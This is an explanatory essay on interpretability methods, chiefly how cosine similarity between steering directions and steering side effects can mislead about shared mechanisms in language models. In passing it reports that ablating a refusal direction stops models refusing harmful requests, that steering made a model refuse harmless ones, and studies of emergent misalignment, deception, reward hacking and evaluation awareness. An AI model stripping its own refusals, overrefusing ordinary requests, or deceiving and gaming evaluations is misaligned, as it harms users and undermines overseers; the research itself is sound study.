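# Inferring shared mechanisms from direction similarity and steering side effects

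## What does it mean for two behaviours to share a mechanism?

Large language models sometimes refuse requests, agree with users who are wrong, and flatter or mislead people. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside these models, have found that many of these behaviours correspond to directions. A direction is a vector in the space of a model's internal activity that strengthens a behaviour when added and weakens it when removed. Researchers usually rely on indirect evidence to judge whether two behaviours share a mechanism or merely occur in the same model. They infer a shared mechanism if the two directions point roughly the same way, or if pushing the model along one of them disturbs the other behaviour. Otherwise, they infer separate mechanisms. Both inferences can be wrong, and understanding why requires some idea of what a direction is and what "mechanism" could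 mean here.

### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described as a communication channel between layers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector for that token alone. Each layer then reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, the layer makes two additions:

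x̃ = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. At any depth, the residual stream is the embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can carry many signals at once, and a later layer can use some of them without using the rest.

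The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects a set of prompts D₊ that bring out the behaviour and a set D₋ that do not, records the stream at one layer and one token position for every prompt, and subtracts the averages:

r = (1/|D₊|) Σ x(p) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ x(p) over D₋

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and for each template token after the instruction, then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on other prompts while changing little else. They grouped the instructions by whether they were harmful, rather than by whether the model refused them. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all harmful instructions and answers nearly all harmless ones,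 so we can't determine from the averages alone whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal.

Two interventions use the direction while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of it, with α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αr

Ablation removes whatever component the stream already has along it, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, with r = r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same amount regardless of x, whereas ablation has no effect if x has no component along r̂. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests; for example, one model declined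 to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

They concluded that the direction mediates refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two operations but treats the results as a sign that the direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it causally mediates refusal. So even for a single behaviour, it is debatable what a successful intervention establishes.

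Researchers also describe models in finer units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called an SAE feature, has its own direction and an activation on each token. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as bombs or harmful requests. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) measures a circuit's faithfulness, the share of an effect that remains when only the circuit can carry it.

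### Similar directions, common components, coupled behaviours

The sentence "these two behaviours share a mechanism" can make any of three claims, and writers often slide from one to another.

The claim that two behaviours share a mechanism may mean that their directions are geometrically similar, with a high cosine and so a small angle between them. This similarity doesn't show what the later layers do with either direction.

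Saying that two behaviours share a mechanism may mean that they depend on some of the same parts of the network, which is called component overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the circuits for two small language tasks and reports that they have about 78% of their attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) in common. This figure depends on how finely one divides the model. Every behaviour passes through the same final matrix that turns the residual stream into word probabilities, so any two behaviours overlap if the division is coarse enough. Overlap can also be asymmetric. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one variant of a task on another variant of the same task, which ought to be an easy case, but only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions.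 Where transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap.

Saying that two behaviours share a mechanism may also mean that changing what drives one behaviour changes the other. This is a causal claim, and the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found pairs of behaviours in which steering towards A strengthens B but steering towards B weakens A. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot represent this difference.

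Coupling between two behaviours implies some overlap in their mechanisms. If changing the driver of A changes B, then B depends on that driver too, at least when the change is one the model could undergo in ordinary use (a large enough intervention will disturb almost any behaviour). But overlap does not imply coupling, because a single attention head can carry one kind of information for A and another for B, and an intervention on the information that A uses may then not affect B. The angle between two directions is not enough to establish either coupling or overlap. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating one refusal direction changes how strongly a model represents another refusal direction orthogonal to it.

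A "shared mechanism", in the useful sense, is therefore a part of the computation that both behaviours causally depend on. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests for this by locating the subspace that governs a phenomenon such as subject–verb agreement in one language, intervening on the same subspace while the model processes another language, and checking whether the effect carries over. The effect carried over across fifteen languages and four models for each of the three grammatical phenomena studied.

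### What can lie behind coupling

Two behaviours may share a mechanism because a single upstream representation drives both. The best-known candidate comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the spread to SAE features that represent misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" with an especially strong effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features of this kind in open-weight models. They induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to near their baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona subspace before any misaligned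 model exists and shows that the same subspace drives the behaviour, which suggests that persona features are more than a by-product of the fine-tuning. If this account is right, a change to the persona affects both insecure code and hostile advice, while a change further downstream, on the path to only one of them, should leave the other unchanged.

Two behaviours can also have separate drivers that feed a common downstream component. Cheng and colleagues built refusal vectors by three different methods. The vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector could carry most of the effect of another. All three vectors target refusal, so the experiment does not show two behaviours sharing a component, but it does show that quite dissimilar vectors can act through largely the same circuit. When two behaviours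 are involved, a common downstream component makes results hard to interpret. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that attention heads selected on one task also matter on another, but notes that both tasks end in a yes or a no. The heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might only help to produce the answer.

The remaining structure is a chain, in which one representation feeds the other. For example, when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, it declines because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Its network has to register the request as harmful and produce a refusal, which are separate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced connections between features in this model and found that features for particular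 dangers feed more general "harmful request" features, which then trigger refusal.

A toy model shows why a chain needs no similarity at all. Let h be the direction for harmfulness and r the direction for refusal, both of length 1 and exactly orthogonal, so that h·r = 0. Suppose one layer reads how far the stream points along h and writes a proportional amount along r:

x_after = x + k(h·x) r, with k > 0

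Now steer along h before this layer, replacing x with x + αh. Afterwards the component along r is

r·x + k(h·x) + kα

Steering by α along the harmfulness direction h raises refusal by kα, although h has zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction r. Steering by α along r instead raises refusal by α but leaves the harmfulness reading unchanged, since h·(x + αr) = h·x. The coupling runs one way, from harmfulness to refusal, between separate representations. Transformer layers can do this because they read and write with different weights. The strength of the link, k, is a property of the layer and cannot be determined by comparing h with r.

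Real networks are messier, but several findings are consistent with this picture. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), suppressing harm-related features in two chat models reduced the activity of a separate set of refusal features by 48% and 51%, compared with 5% and 19% for suppressing random features. The results in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fit a one-way influence from harmfulness to refusal. Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction produces refusals, but generally only the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer when asked whether the request could cause harm.

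The link can also be partial or weak. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal in the open model OLMo-3 responds to a harm signal within the model's moral representations, but about three-quarters of its causal input comes from outside those representations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a harm signal added at layer 10 of a multilingual model died out before it reached the output. Fine-tuning can also change the strength of the link. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make models harder to jailbreak.

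### Why it matters which structure is present

A developer who trains away one bad disposition would like to know whether others will disappear too. Sometimes they seem to. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model then beat an otherwise matched one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and did significantly worse on one. But when the researchers compared many OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations correlated only weakly (0.107 on average), though more than expected by chance.

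Other dispositions barely generalise to different behaviours. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models for sycophancy made them less than 5 percentage points more misaligned. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) could steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately, and they warn that stopping a model from agreeing with false claims may not stop it from flattering.

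The effect of a correction depends on where in the structure it acts. If it changes a common upstream source, it should affect every behaviour that source drives. If it changes a common downstream component, both behaviours may disappear from the output while their separate drivers stay intact and able to act through another route. In a chain, a correction affects only what is downstream of it. For example, a model trained to refuse more often need not represent anything new as harmful. In the opposite case, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely altered their internal representation of harmfulness.

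Transfer between behaviours after training does not by itself show whether they share a mechanism, because training changes many weights at once. The result of the health experiment could come from a common source of good conduct, or from training that improved several separate dispositions at the same time. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking inside the model. Researchers have mostly relied on three kinds of evidence that are fairly easy to collect: the cosine similarity of two directions, the side effects of steering along one of them, and the SAE features that two behaviours share.

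## What does the cosine similarity of two directions measure?

Cosine similarity is the cheapest of the three kinds of evidence to collect, because anyone who already has two directions can compute it in one step:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so doubling u leaves it unchanged, although it doubles the vector that steering adds at a given α.

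Steering the residual stream one unit along u moves it cos(u, v) units along v. The square of the cosine is the share of v's squared length that lies along u. If the cosine is 0.5, that share is one-quarter, and the other three-quarters is perpendicular to u.

### How large a cosine can chance produce?

Unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly 0. We can estimate how far from 0 it typically is by drawing two unit vectors u and v uniformly at random in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that v = (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first entry of u. The squares of u's d entries sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The first entry's distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096, a common width for a residual stream, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

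By this standard a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from chance, and almost any two behaviours would count as similar. But the standard is too easy to pass, because real activations vary far more along some axes than along others. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis (the axes along which the activations are uncorrelated), the effective number of dimensions is

d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

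Two independent random vectors with these variances have a dot product with variance Σλᵢ² and squared lengths of about Σλᵢ each, so their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√d_eff. Suppose 20 of the 4,096 axes hold 60% of the variance and the other 4,076 hold the rest, with the variance split evenly within each group. Then d_eff is only about 55, even though every axis is in use. The standard deviation is about 0.13, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. A researcher can also measure the chance level by shuffling the prompt labels many times, computing a difference in means each time, and comparing the resulting vectors.

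The same cosine can look low or high depending on what it is compared with. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, such as declining hate speech or declining a request that is too vague. Typical cosines are 0.4 to 0.6, and the paper describes many of the directions as substantially dissimilar. That is fair relative to a perfect match of 1, but the directions are also far more alike than chance would predict. Their typical cosines lie at least 25 standard deviations above the naive chance level, and about three to four above the level for 50 effective dimensions. Some of the similarity may come from harmless prompts that most of the 11 sets share.

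### The number depends on the inner product

The ordinary dot product is one choice among many. Any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length defines another inner product, with its own cosine:

cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

When M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. The directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If M instead has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, then uᵀMv = 0.8 and uᵀMu = vᵀMv = 1, so their cosine is 0.8. For any two directions that are not parallel and any value strictly between −1 and 1, some M makes their cosine equal that value. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that rotating or uniformly scaling the space preserves cosines, but a general change of coordinates does not.

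Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not single out the model's own coordinates, so those coordinates don't settle which cosine is correct. To predict the next word, a model takes the dot product of a context vector (in effect, the final state of the residual stream) with a word vector for each candidate word, and turns the results into probabilities. Suppose the context vector is (3, 2) and one word vector is (1, 1), which gives 5. Now multiply the first entry of every word vector by 3, and divide the first entry of every context vector by 3. The word vector becomes (3, 1) and the context vector becomes (1, 2), and their dot product is still 5. The same holds for every word and context, so the predictions don't change. But the word-side directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which had a cosine of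 0, have become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one cosine to the other.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to choose the inner product by what it ought to make orthogonal. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English/French and male/female qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian do not. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are always orthogonal. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across words picked at random from the vocabulary, Park and colleagues arrived at

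⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The orthogonality requirement alone leaves d numbers undetermined. They set all of these to 1, and acknowledge that they have no principle for picking a unique choice.

Computing a cosine with this inner product is the same as whitening the word vectors and then taking an ordinary cosine. Whitening multiplies each vector by C^(−1/2) so that the vectors have the same variance in every direction. In the stretched coordinates above, suppose the word vectors have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first entry by 3, which turns (3, 1) and (3, −1) back into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine returns to 0. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also presents the causal inner product as a change of coordinates that does not affect the model's output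 probabilities.

For steering vectors, the matrix is C instead of C⁻¹, because they are in the same space as the context vectors, which shrink wherever the word vectors stretch. Using the wrong matrix can reverse the sign of the cosine. With variances of 9 and 1, for example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a causal cosine of −0.8 if they are word-side directions and +0.8 if they are steering vectors.

Park and colleagues used the causal inner product to compare 27 concepts in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and found most pairs nearly orthogonal, apart from blocks of related concepts such as verb forms and pairs of languages. This near-orthogonality is weaker evidence for the causal inner product than their intervention results. Steering along the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, as the theory predicts.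 *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) finds near-orthogonality practically everywhere, including in places where it should not occur. The chance level explains part of this, because whitening equalises the variances, which raises the effective number of dimensions of the word vectors to d and pushes the cosines of unrelated directions down to about 1/√d.

A more basic limit for studying refusal or sycophancy is that Park and colleagues' derivation covers only the last step of the network. They leave intermediate layers, where most behaviour directions come from, to future work. The layers downstream of such a direction define their own inner product through the Jacobian (the matrix of how sensitive their outputs are to small changes in their inputs), and it need not resemble either the ordinary or the causal inner product.

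Nearly everyone uses the ordinary cosine, and there is some reason to think this choice isn't arbitrary. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) analyses a simplified model of next-word prediction and argues that, although the training objective doesn't fix an inner product, gradient descent can still favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under the ordinary Euclidean one. This would explain why ordinary cosines often make semantic sense. But it is only a tendency in a simplified setting, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular cosine in a particular middle layer means anything.

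Cosines between attention keys are even harder to justify as a measure of similarity. Attention layers compute queries and keys, vectors whose dot product determines how much one token position draws on another. Yao and colleagues note that applying an invertible transformation to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys changes nothing the model does, so the cosine between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes. Schemes that encode token positions by rotating queries and keys limit which transformations work, but some still do. These transformations leave the residual stream unchanged, so the objection does not apply to cosines there.

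Comparing a steering vector with the weights of a linear probe, a classifier that reads a property off the activations, is also doubtful. Both are lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If the first axis is multiplied by 3, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), while a probe (1, 1) must become (1/3, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.6, even though the steering vector's effect and the probe's readings are unchanged.

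A fair objection is that researchers study one trained model, with one set of weights, and its cosines are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that anyone making a more general claim must show that the cosines stay stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

### Self-agreement and the correction for noise

Even with the inner product settled, researchers can compare only estimates of the directions, made from a limited number of prompts. Noise in the estimates pulls the cosine towards 0, so two behaviours with identical directions can look different. Self-agreement, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate data, measures how large this effect is.

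Write an estimate of u as u + e, where e is noise. In a high-dimensional space, independent noise is nearly orthogonal to u, to v and to the noise in other estimates. Two estimates of u therefore have a dot product of about |u|², and each has a squared length of about |u|² + |e|². Their cosine, the self-agreement, is

a_u = |u|² / (|u|² + |e|²)

The same reasoning applied to one estimate of u and one of v shows that the noise leaves their dot product roughly unchanged but makes both vectors longer. Hence

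observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(a_u a_v)

and dividing by the square root recovers the true value. Psychologists, who use the same formula for unreliable test scores, call it the correction for attenuation. Suppose the observed cosine is 0.45 and the self-agreements are 0.6 and 0.7. The square root of 0.42 is about 0.65, so the corrected cosine is about 0.69. Without the correction, 0.45 looks like modest similarity. But these estimates could not have scored above 0.65 even if the two directions were the same.

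The self-agreements must come from samples as large as those behind the observed cosine. Researchers often split their data in half to measure self-agreement but compute the observed cosine from directions estimated on all of it. Doubling the data halves the squared length of the noise, which raises a self-agreement of a to 2a/(1 + a). In the example, self-agreements of 0.6 and 0.7 would become 0.75 and 0.82, lowering the corrected cosine from 0.69 to 0.57. The correction also assumes that the noise in the two estimates is independent, which is false if they share prompts. A corrected value well above 1 suggests a problem of this kind.

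Separate estimates of the same direction often have a high cosine. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that store facts from a conversation and look them up later. The paper computes one direction for relying on stored memories and another for relying on the same facts given as plain context in the prompt. Two estimates of the memory direction from separate halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.94, whereas the memory and plain-context directions had a cosine of 0.74. If the plain-context direction is equally stable (the paper reports stability only for the memory direction), correcting for noise raises the second cosine only to 0.78, so noise accounts for little of the difference. Chance similarity is a larger concern, because these vectors record the activations of just ten features, and cosines between random vectors with ten entries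 have a standard deviation of about 0.32.

The refusal experiments in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* can be used to check the correction. The researchers built a reference direction from 11,872 harmful requests that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered, then re-estimated it 100 times from random samples of 32 requests of each kind. The new estimates had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the reference, though a table in the same paper gives 0.92. The reference contains almost no noise, so only one of the two vectors in each comparison is too long. By the formula, a cosine of 0.96 with the reference should therefore correspond to a self-agreement of 0.96², or 0.92. A separate split-half analysis in the paper also gives 0.92.

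That analysis also includes a second contrast, between harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and harmless requests that it answered. The direction from this contrast has a self-agreement of 0.77 and a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. The correction raises the cosine only to 0.12, and the researchers got the same value by averaging the estimates of each direction before comparing them. So noise does not explain why the two directions look different. Refusal varies in the second contrast while every request is harmless, and the researchers conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than a generic refusal axis.

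High self-agreement can overstate how reliable a direction is. For some categories the same paper reports cosines of up to 0.99 between repeated estimates, but several of the prompt pools are small. Any two samples of 32 from the 47 available hate-speech prompts share at least 17 prompts, so part of their noise is the same. Resampling one dataset also gives little indication of how the direction would change with another. When the researchers rebuilt the refusal direction from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that are harmful or merely sound harmful, its mean cosine with directions from the original data was 0.70. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven prompt formats and found that they gave distinct steering vectors for the same behaviour, with similar overall performance. If the directions for two behaviours come from different datasets,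 a value like 0.70 is a more realistic ceiling for their cosine than 0.96.

### Layer and token position

A difference in means is specific to one layer and one token position, so "the refusal direction" of a model is only one of many such vectors. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses layer 16 and the second-to-last prompt token for steering, but layer 12 and the fifth-to-last token for ablation.

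The cosine can change considerably with the layer and token position at which the activations are read. The cosine of 0.74 between the memory and plain-context directions pools features from several layers. At layer 34 alone, Mao and colleagues found a cosine of 0.55, with a self-agreement of 0.95. Token position matters because the residual stream carries different information at different points in the prompt. Just before the answer begins, it reflects the response the model is about to give as well as how the model interpreted the request. The directions for two behaviours that lead to similar opening words could therefore have a high cosine there and a much lower one a few tokens earlier.

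Researchers can also overstate the similarity by reporting only the layer and token position with the largest cosine. A model with 32 layers and five candidate token positions gives 160 cosines for each pair of behaviours. If all of them came from chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.14, the largest would usually exceed 0.3. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are not independent, but it does not disappear.

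Comparing directions from different layers also assumes that each entry plays the same role in both layers. Yao and colleagues observe that researchers often carry a vector between layers because both have d entries, without showing that this assumption holds. It is partly justified because a component written to the residual stream at one layer can persist for many more. But later layers can also overwrite or rotate that component, and then a low cosine may reflect the distance between the layers rather than a difference between the behaviours.

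Suppose a study avoids all these problems and reports a corrected cosine of 0.69 between two behaviours at layer 20, at the last prompt token, under the ordinary inner product. This result shows that the directions overlap at that layer and token under that inner product, with a little under half of each one's squared length lying along the other. Later layers might respond to the overlapping part, the rest, or both, so only experiments can show how well the cosine predicts the side effects of steering.

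## When does similarity come from the prompts?

Two directions can have a high cosine because their sets of prompts resemble each other, and a researcher should rule out this simpler explanation before running such experiments. A difference in means captures everything that differs on average between the prompts with the behaviour and those without it. If the prompts that bring out sycophancy are also longer and warmer in tone, the sycophancy direction includes length and warmth. Researchers often write the prompts for several behaviours in the same way, so the directions share these unrelated features even if the model processes the behaviours separately.

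### A nuisance component in both directions

Let u and v be two orthogonal concept vectors of length 1, and let n be a vector of length 1, orthogonal to both, that stands for a nuisance such as writing style. Suppose each estimated direction contains s units of the nuisance:

a = u + s n and b = v + s n

All the products between u, v and n are 0, so a·b = s². Both directions have squared length 1 + s², and therefore

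cos(a, b) = s² / (1 + s²)

The cosine is 0.2 at s = 0.5, 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.8 at s = 2. It equals the share of each direction's squared length that comes from the nuisance. If the nuisance has opposite signs in the two directions, because one behaviour has the longer prompts and the other the shorter ones, the cosine is −s²/(1 + s²), and unrelated behaviours look opposed.

Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the nuisance is a real difference between the sets, not noise. Self-agreement doesn't reveal it either, since both halves of the data contain it. Correcting for noise only makes the cosine larger.

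*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of one Qwen3 base model, each fine-tuned on a different trait. The direction for a trait is the average shift in layer-31 activations from the base model over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines are positive, so even traits with opposite behaviour do not have opposite directions. This is mainly because the directions share an axis that reflects fine-tuning in general. The axis makes up about 52% of each direction's norm. If this is a share of length, the axis adds 0.52², or about 0.27, to every cosine.

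Style could also explain a result about sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposed that sycophancy is a combination of more basic personality traits. The traits came from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Jain and colleagues created 200 contrasting pairs of prompts for each trait and for sycophancy, and computed the directions in four small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion. It was also notably similar to the one for honesty-humility, but had little or no similarity to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. They interpreted a high cosine similarity as a sign that a trait may be a major contributor to sycophancy.

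The cosines alone don't support that reading. Extraverted and sycophantic text may both be enthusiastic, in which case the two directions would share a component that reflects enthusiasm rather than either trait. Even without such a component, a cosine doesn't measure how much one trait contributes to another. If the sycophancy direction were identical to the agreeableness direction, and agreeableness had a cosine of 0.6 with extraversion, then sycophancy would also have a cosine of 0.6 with extraversion, even though extraversion contributed nothing to it. The ranking also depends on which traits are on the list.

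The similarity to honesty-humility leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In HEXACO, people who score low on this trait flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one part of the trait, amplifies sycophancy, but one of the combinations they propose for sycophancy subtracts modesty. They call the results preliminary and leave the causal tests, such as adding and removing the combined directions, to a later version. They also want prompts with more varied language and style, to make the trait directions less entangled.

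### A baseline that both directions subtract

Researchers often subtract the same "neutral" average from the averages for several behaviours. Let p and q be the average activations for two behaviours and c the neutral average, so that the directions are p − c and q − c. Suppose the behaviours are unrelated, and the three averages scatter independently around a common centre with the same expected squared distance V. Measured from that centre,

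(p − c)·(q − c) = p·q − p·c − c·q + c·c

The first three terms average 0 and the last averages V. Each direction has an expected squared length of 2V, so in a high-dimensional space the cosine is about V/2V, or 0.5. Geometrically, three independent points in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The angle at the neutral corner is about 60°, which has a cosine of 0.5.

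If the scatter is sampling noise, a larger neutral set helps. With nine times as many neutral prompts as behaviour prompts, the neutral average contributes V/9 instead of V, and the expected cosine falls to (V/9)/(V + V/9), or 0.1. But the neutral prompts may also differ from both behaviour sets in content. If they are all short factual questions, for example, adding more of them would not remove that difference.

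When directions share a baseline, 0.5 can therefore be a better reference point than 0. The cosines between 11 kinds of refusal, most of which share harmless prompts, are 0.4 to 0.6, as one would expect if all the refusal sets and the harmless set were equally far apart. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.25 between the directions for two kinds of refusal, which share a neutral set. It checks for a baseline artefact by separating the two kinds directly. This shows that they differ, but not how much of the 0.25 comes from the neutral set.

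A study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, lets us estimate the size of the effect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and wrapped the same task text in each. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions for each of ten open models. The directions had 27.3% of their variance in common, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing.

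These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between two directions with no framing in common. If the directions share only their baseline, the ordinary-use framing, the cosine more than doubles, to about 0.59 (0.273 + 0.315). The shares predict an average cosine of 0.375 over all pairs, which matches the 0.3749 that Noël measured.

### Emotion directions from different speakers

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) measured how much shared data inflated the similarity between emotion directions in Moshi, an open speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The data were English recordings of ten speakers, with 800 clips each of angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral speech. Kuli wrote each recording into the model's own output stream, so the model ran as if it were producing the speech, and averaged the residual stream over the last few frames. The direction for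 each emotion was its average minus the neutral average. All four directions therefore shared the same speakers and baseline.

Kuli then built every direction from one half of the speakers and compared it with the directions from the other half. At layer 24, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with its counterpart from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. For the happy direction, the same two cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. The sad direction was more distinct, as its cosine with its counterpart was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

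When the two directions came from different speakers, five for each, the cosines between different emotions were about a third lower than when both directions used all ten. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity. That probably overstates the effect of shared voices, because directions from five speakers are also noisier than directions from ten. By the rule for doubling the data, self-agreements of 0.65 and 0.60 would rise to about 0.79 and 0.75 with ten speakers per direction, and the cosine between the two emotions would be about 23% higher. Shared voices would then account for closer to a fifth of the original similarity.

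The cosine of 0.60 between angry and surprise is nearly as high as the data allow, because angry has a cosine of only 0.65 with itself across speakers. Shared speakers cannot explain this similarity, but the baseline might. Both halves still subtract neutral speech, although they use different recordings of it, so any general contrast between animated and flat delivery would remain in the angry, happy and surprise directions.

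That common component affects the model's speech. When Kuli steered towards anger, an emotion classifier gave the speech an average score of 0.33 for happy and only 0.18 for angry, compared with 0.72 for real angry speech. Steering towards surprise gave 0.46 for happy and 0.14 for surprise. Only steering towards sadness fully reached its target, scoring 0.65 for sad, compared with 0.45 for real sad speech. Yet a linear probe could tell angry, happy and surprised speech apart with up to 68% accuracy on speakers it was not trained on, where chance is 33%. The model's activations therefore distinguish these emotions, but subtracting neutral speech mostly isolates what they have in common.

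Subtracting the common component to fix this worked poorly. When Kuli removed the leading axis that the four directions shared, the cosine between angry and happy went from +0.69 to −0.56, and steering towards anger gave an angry score of only 0.02. Removing half of it raised the angry score from 0.18 to 0.29 and halved the happy score, but it made steering towards surprise worse, so the axis also contributed something useful to steering.

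The subtraction also accounts for part of the negative cosine. If k directions have equal length after their mean is removed, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four directions. Removing a leading axis has a similar effect when most of the directions lie close to it.

The study covers one compressed model and one set of recordings, and relies on a classifier instead of human listeners. Part of the failure with anger also comes from the model's limited ability to produce it. When Moshi re-rendered real angry recordings, they kept only 40% of their angry score.

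### How prompts can hide an overlap

Nuisance components can also make similar directions look different. Suppose two directions contain the same concept u, but their prompts use different templates, with orthogonal nuisance vectors n₁ and n₂:

a = u + s n₁ and b = u + s n₂

The dot product is now 1, and the cosine is 1/(1 + s²). At s = 1 this is 0.5, the same as for two unrelated concepts with a common nuisance of the same length. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore come from two directions that share only a concept or only a template.

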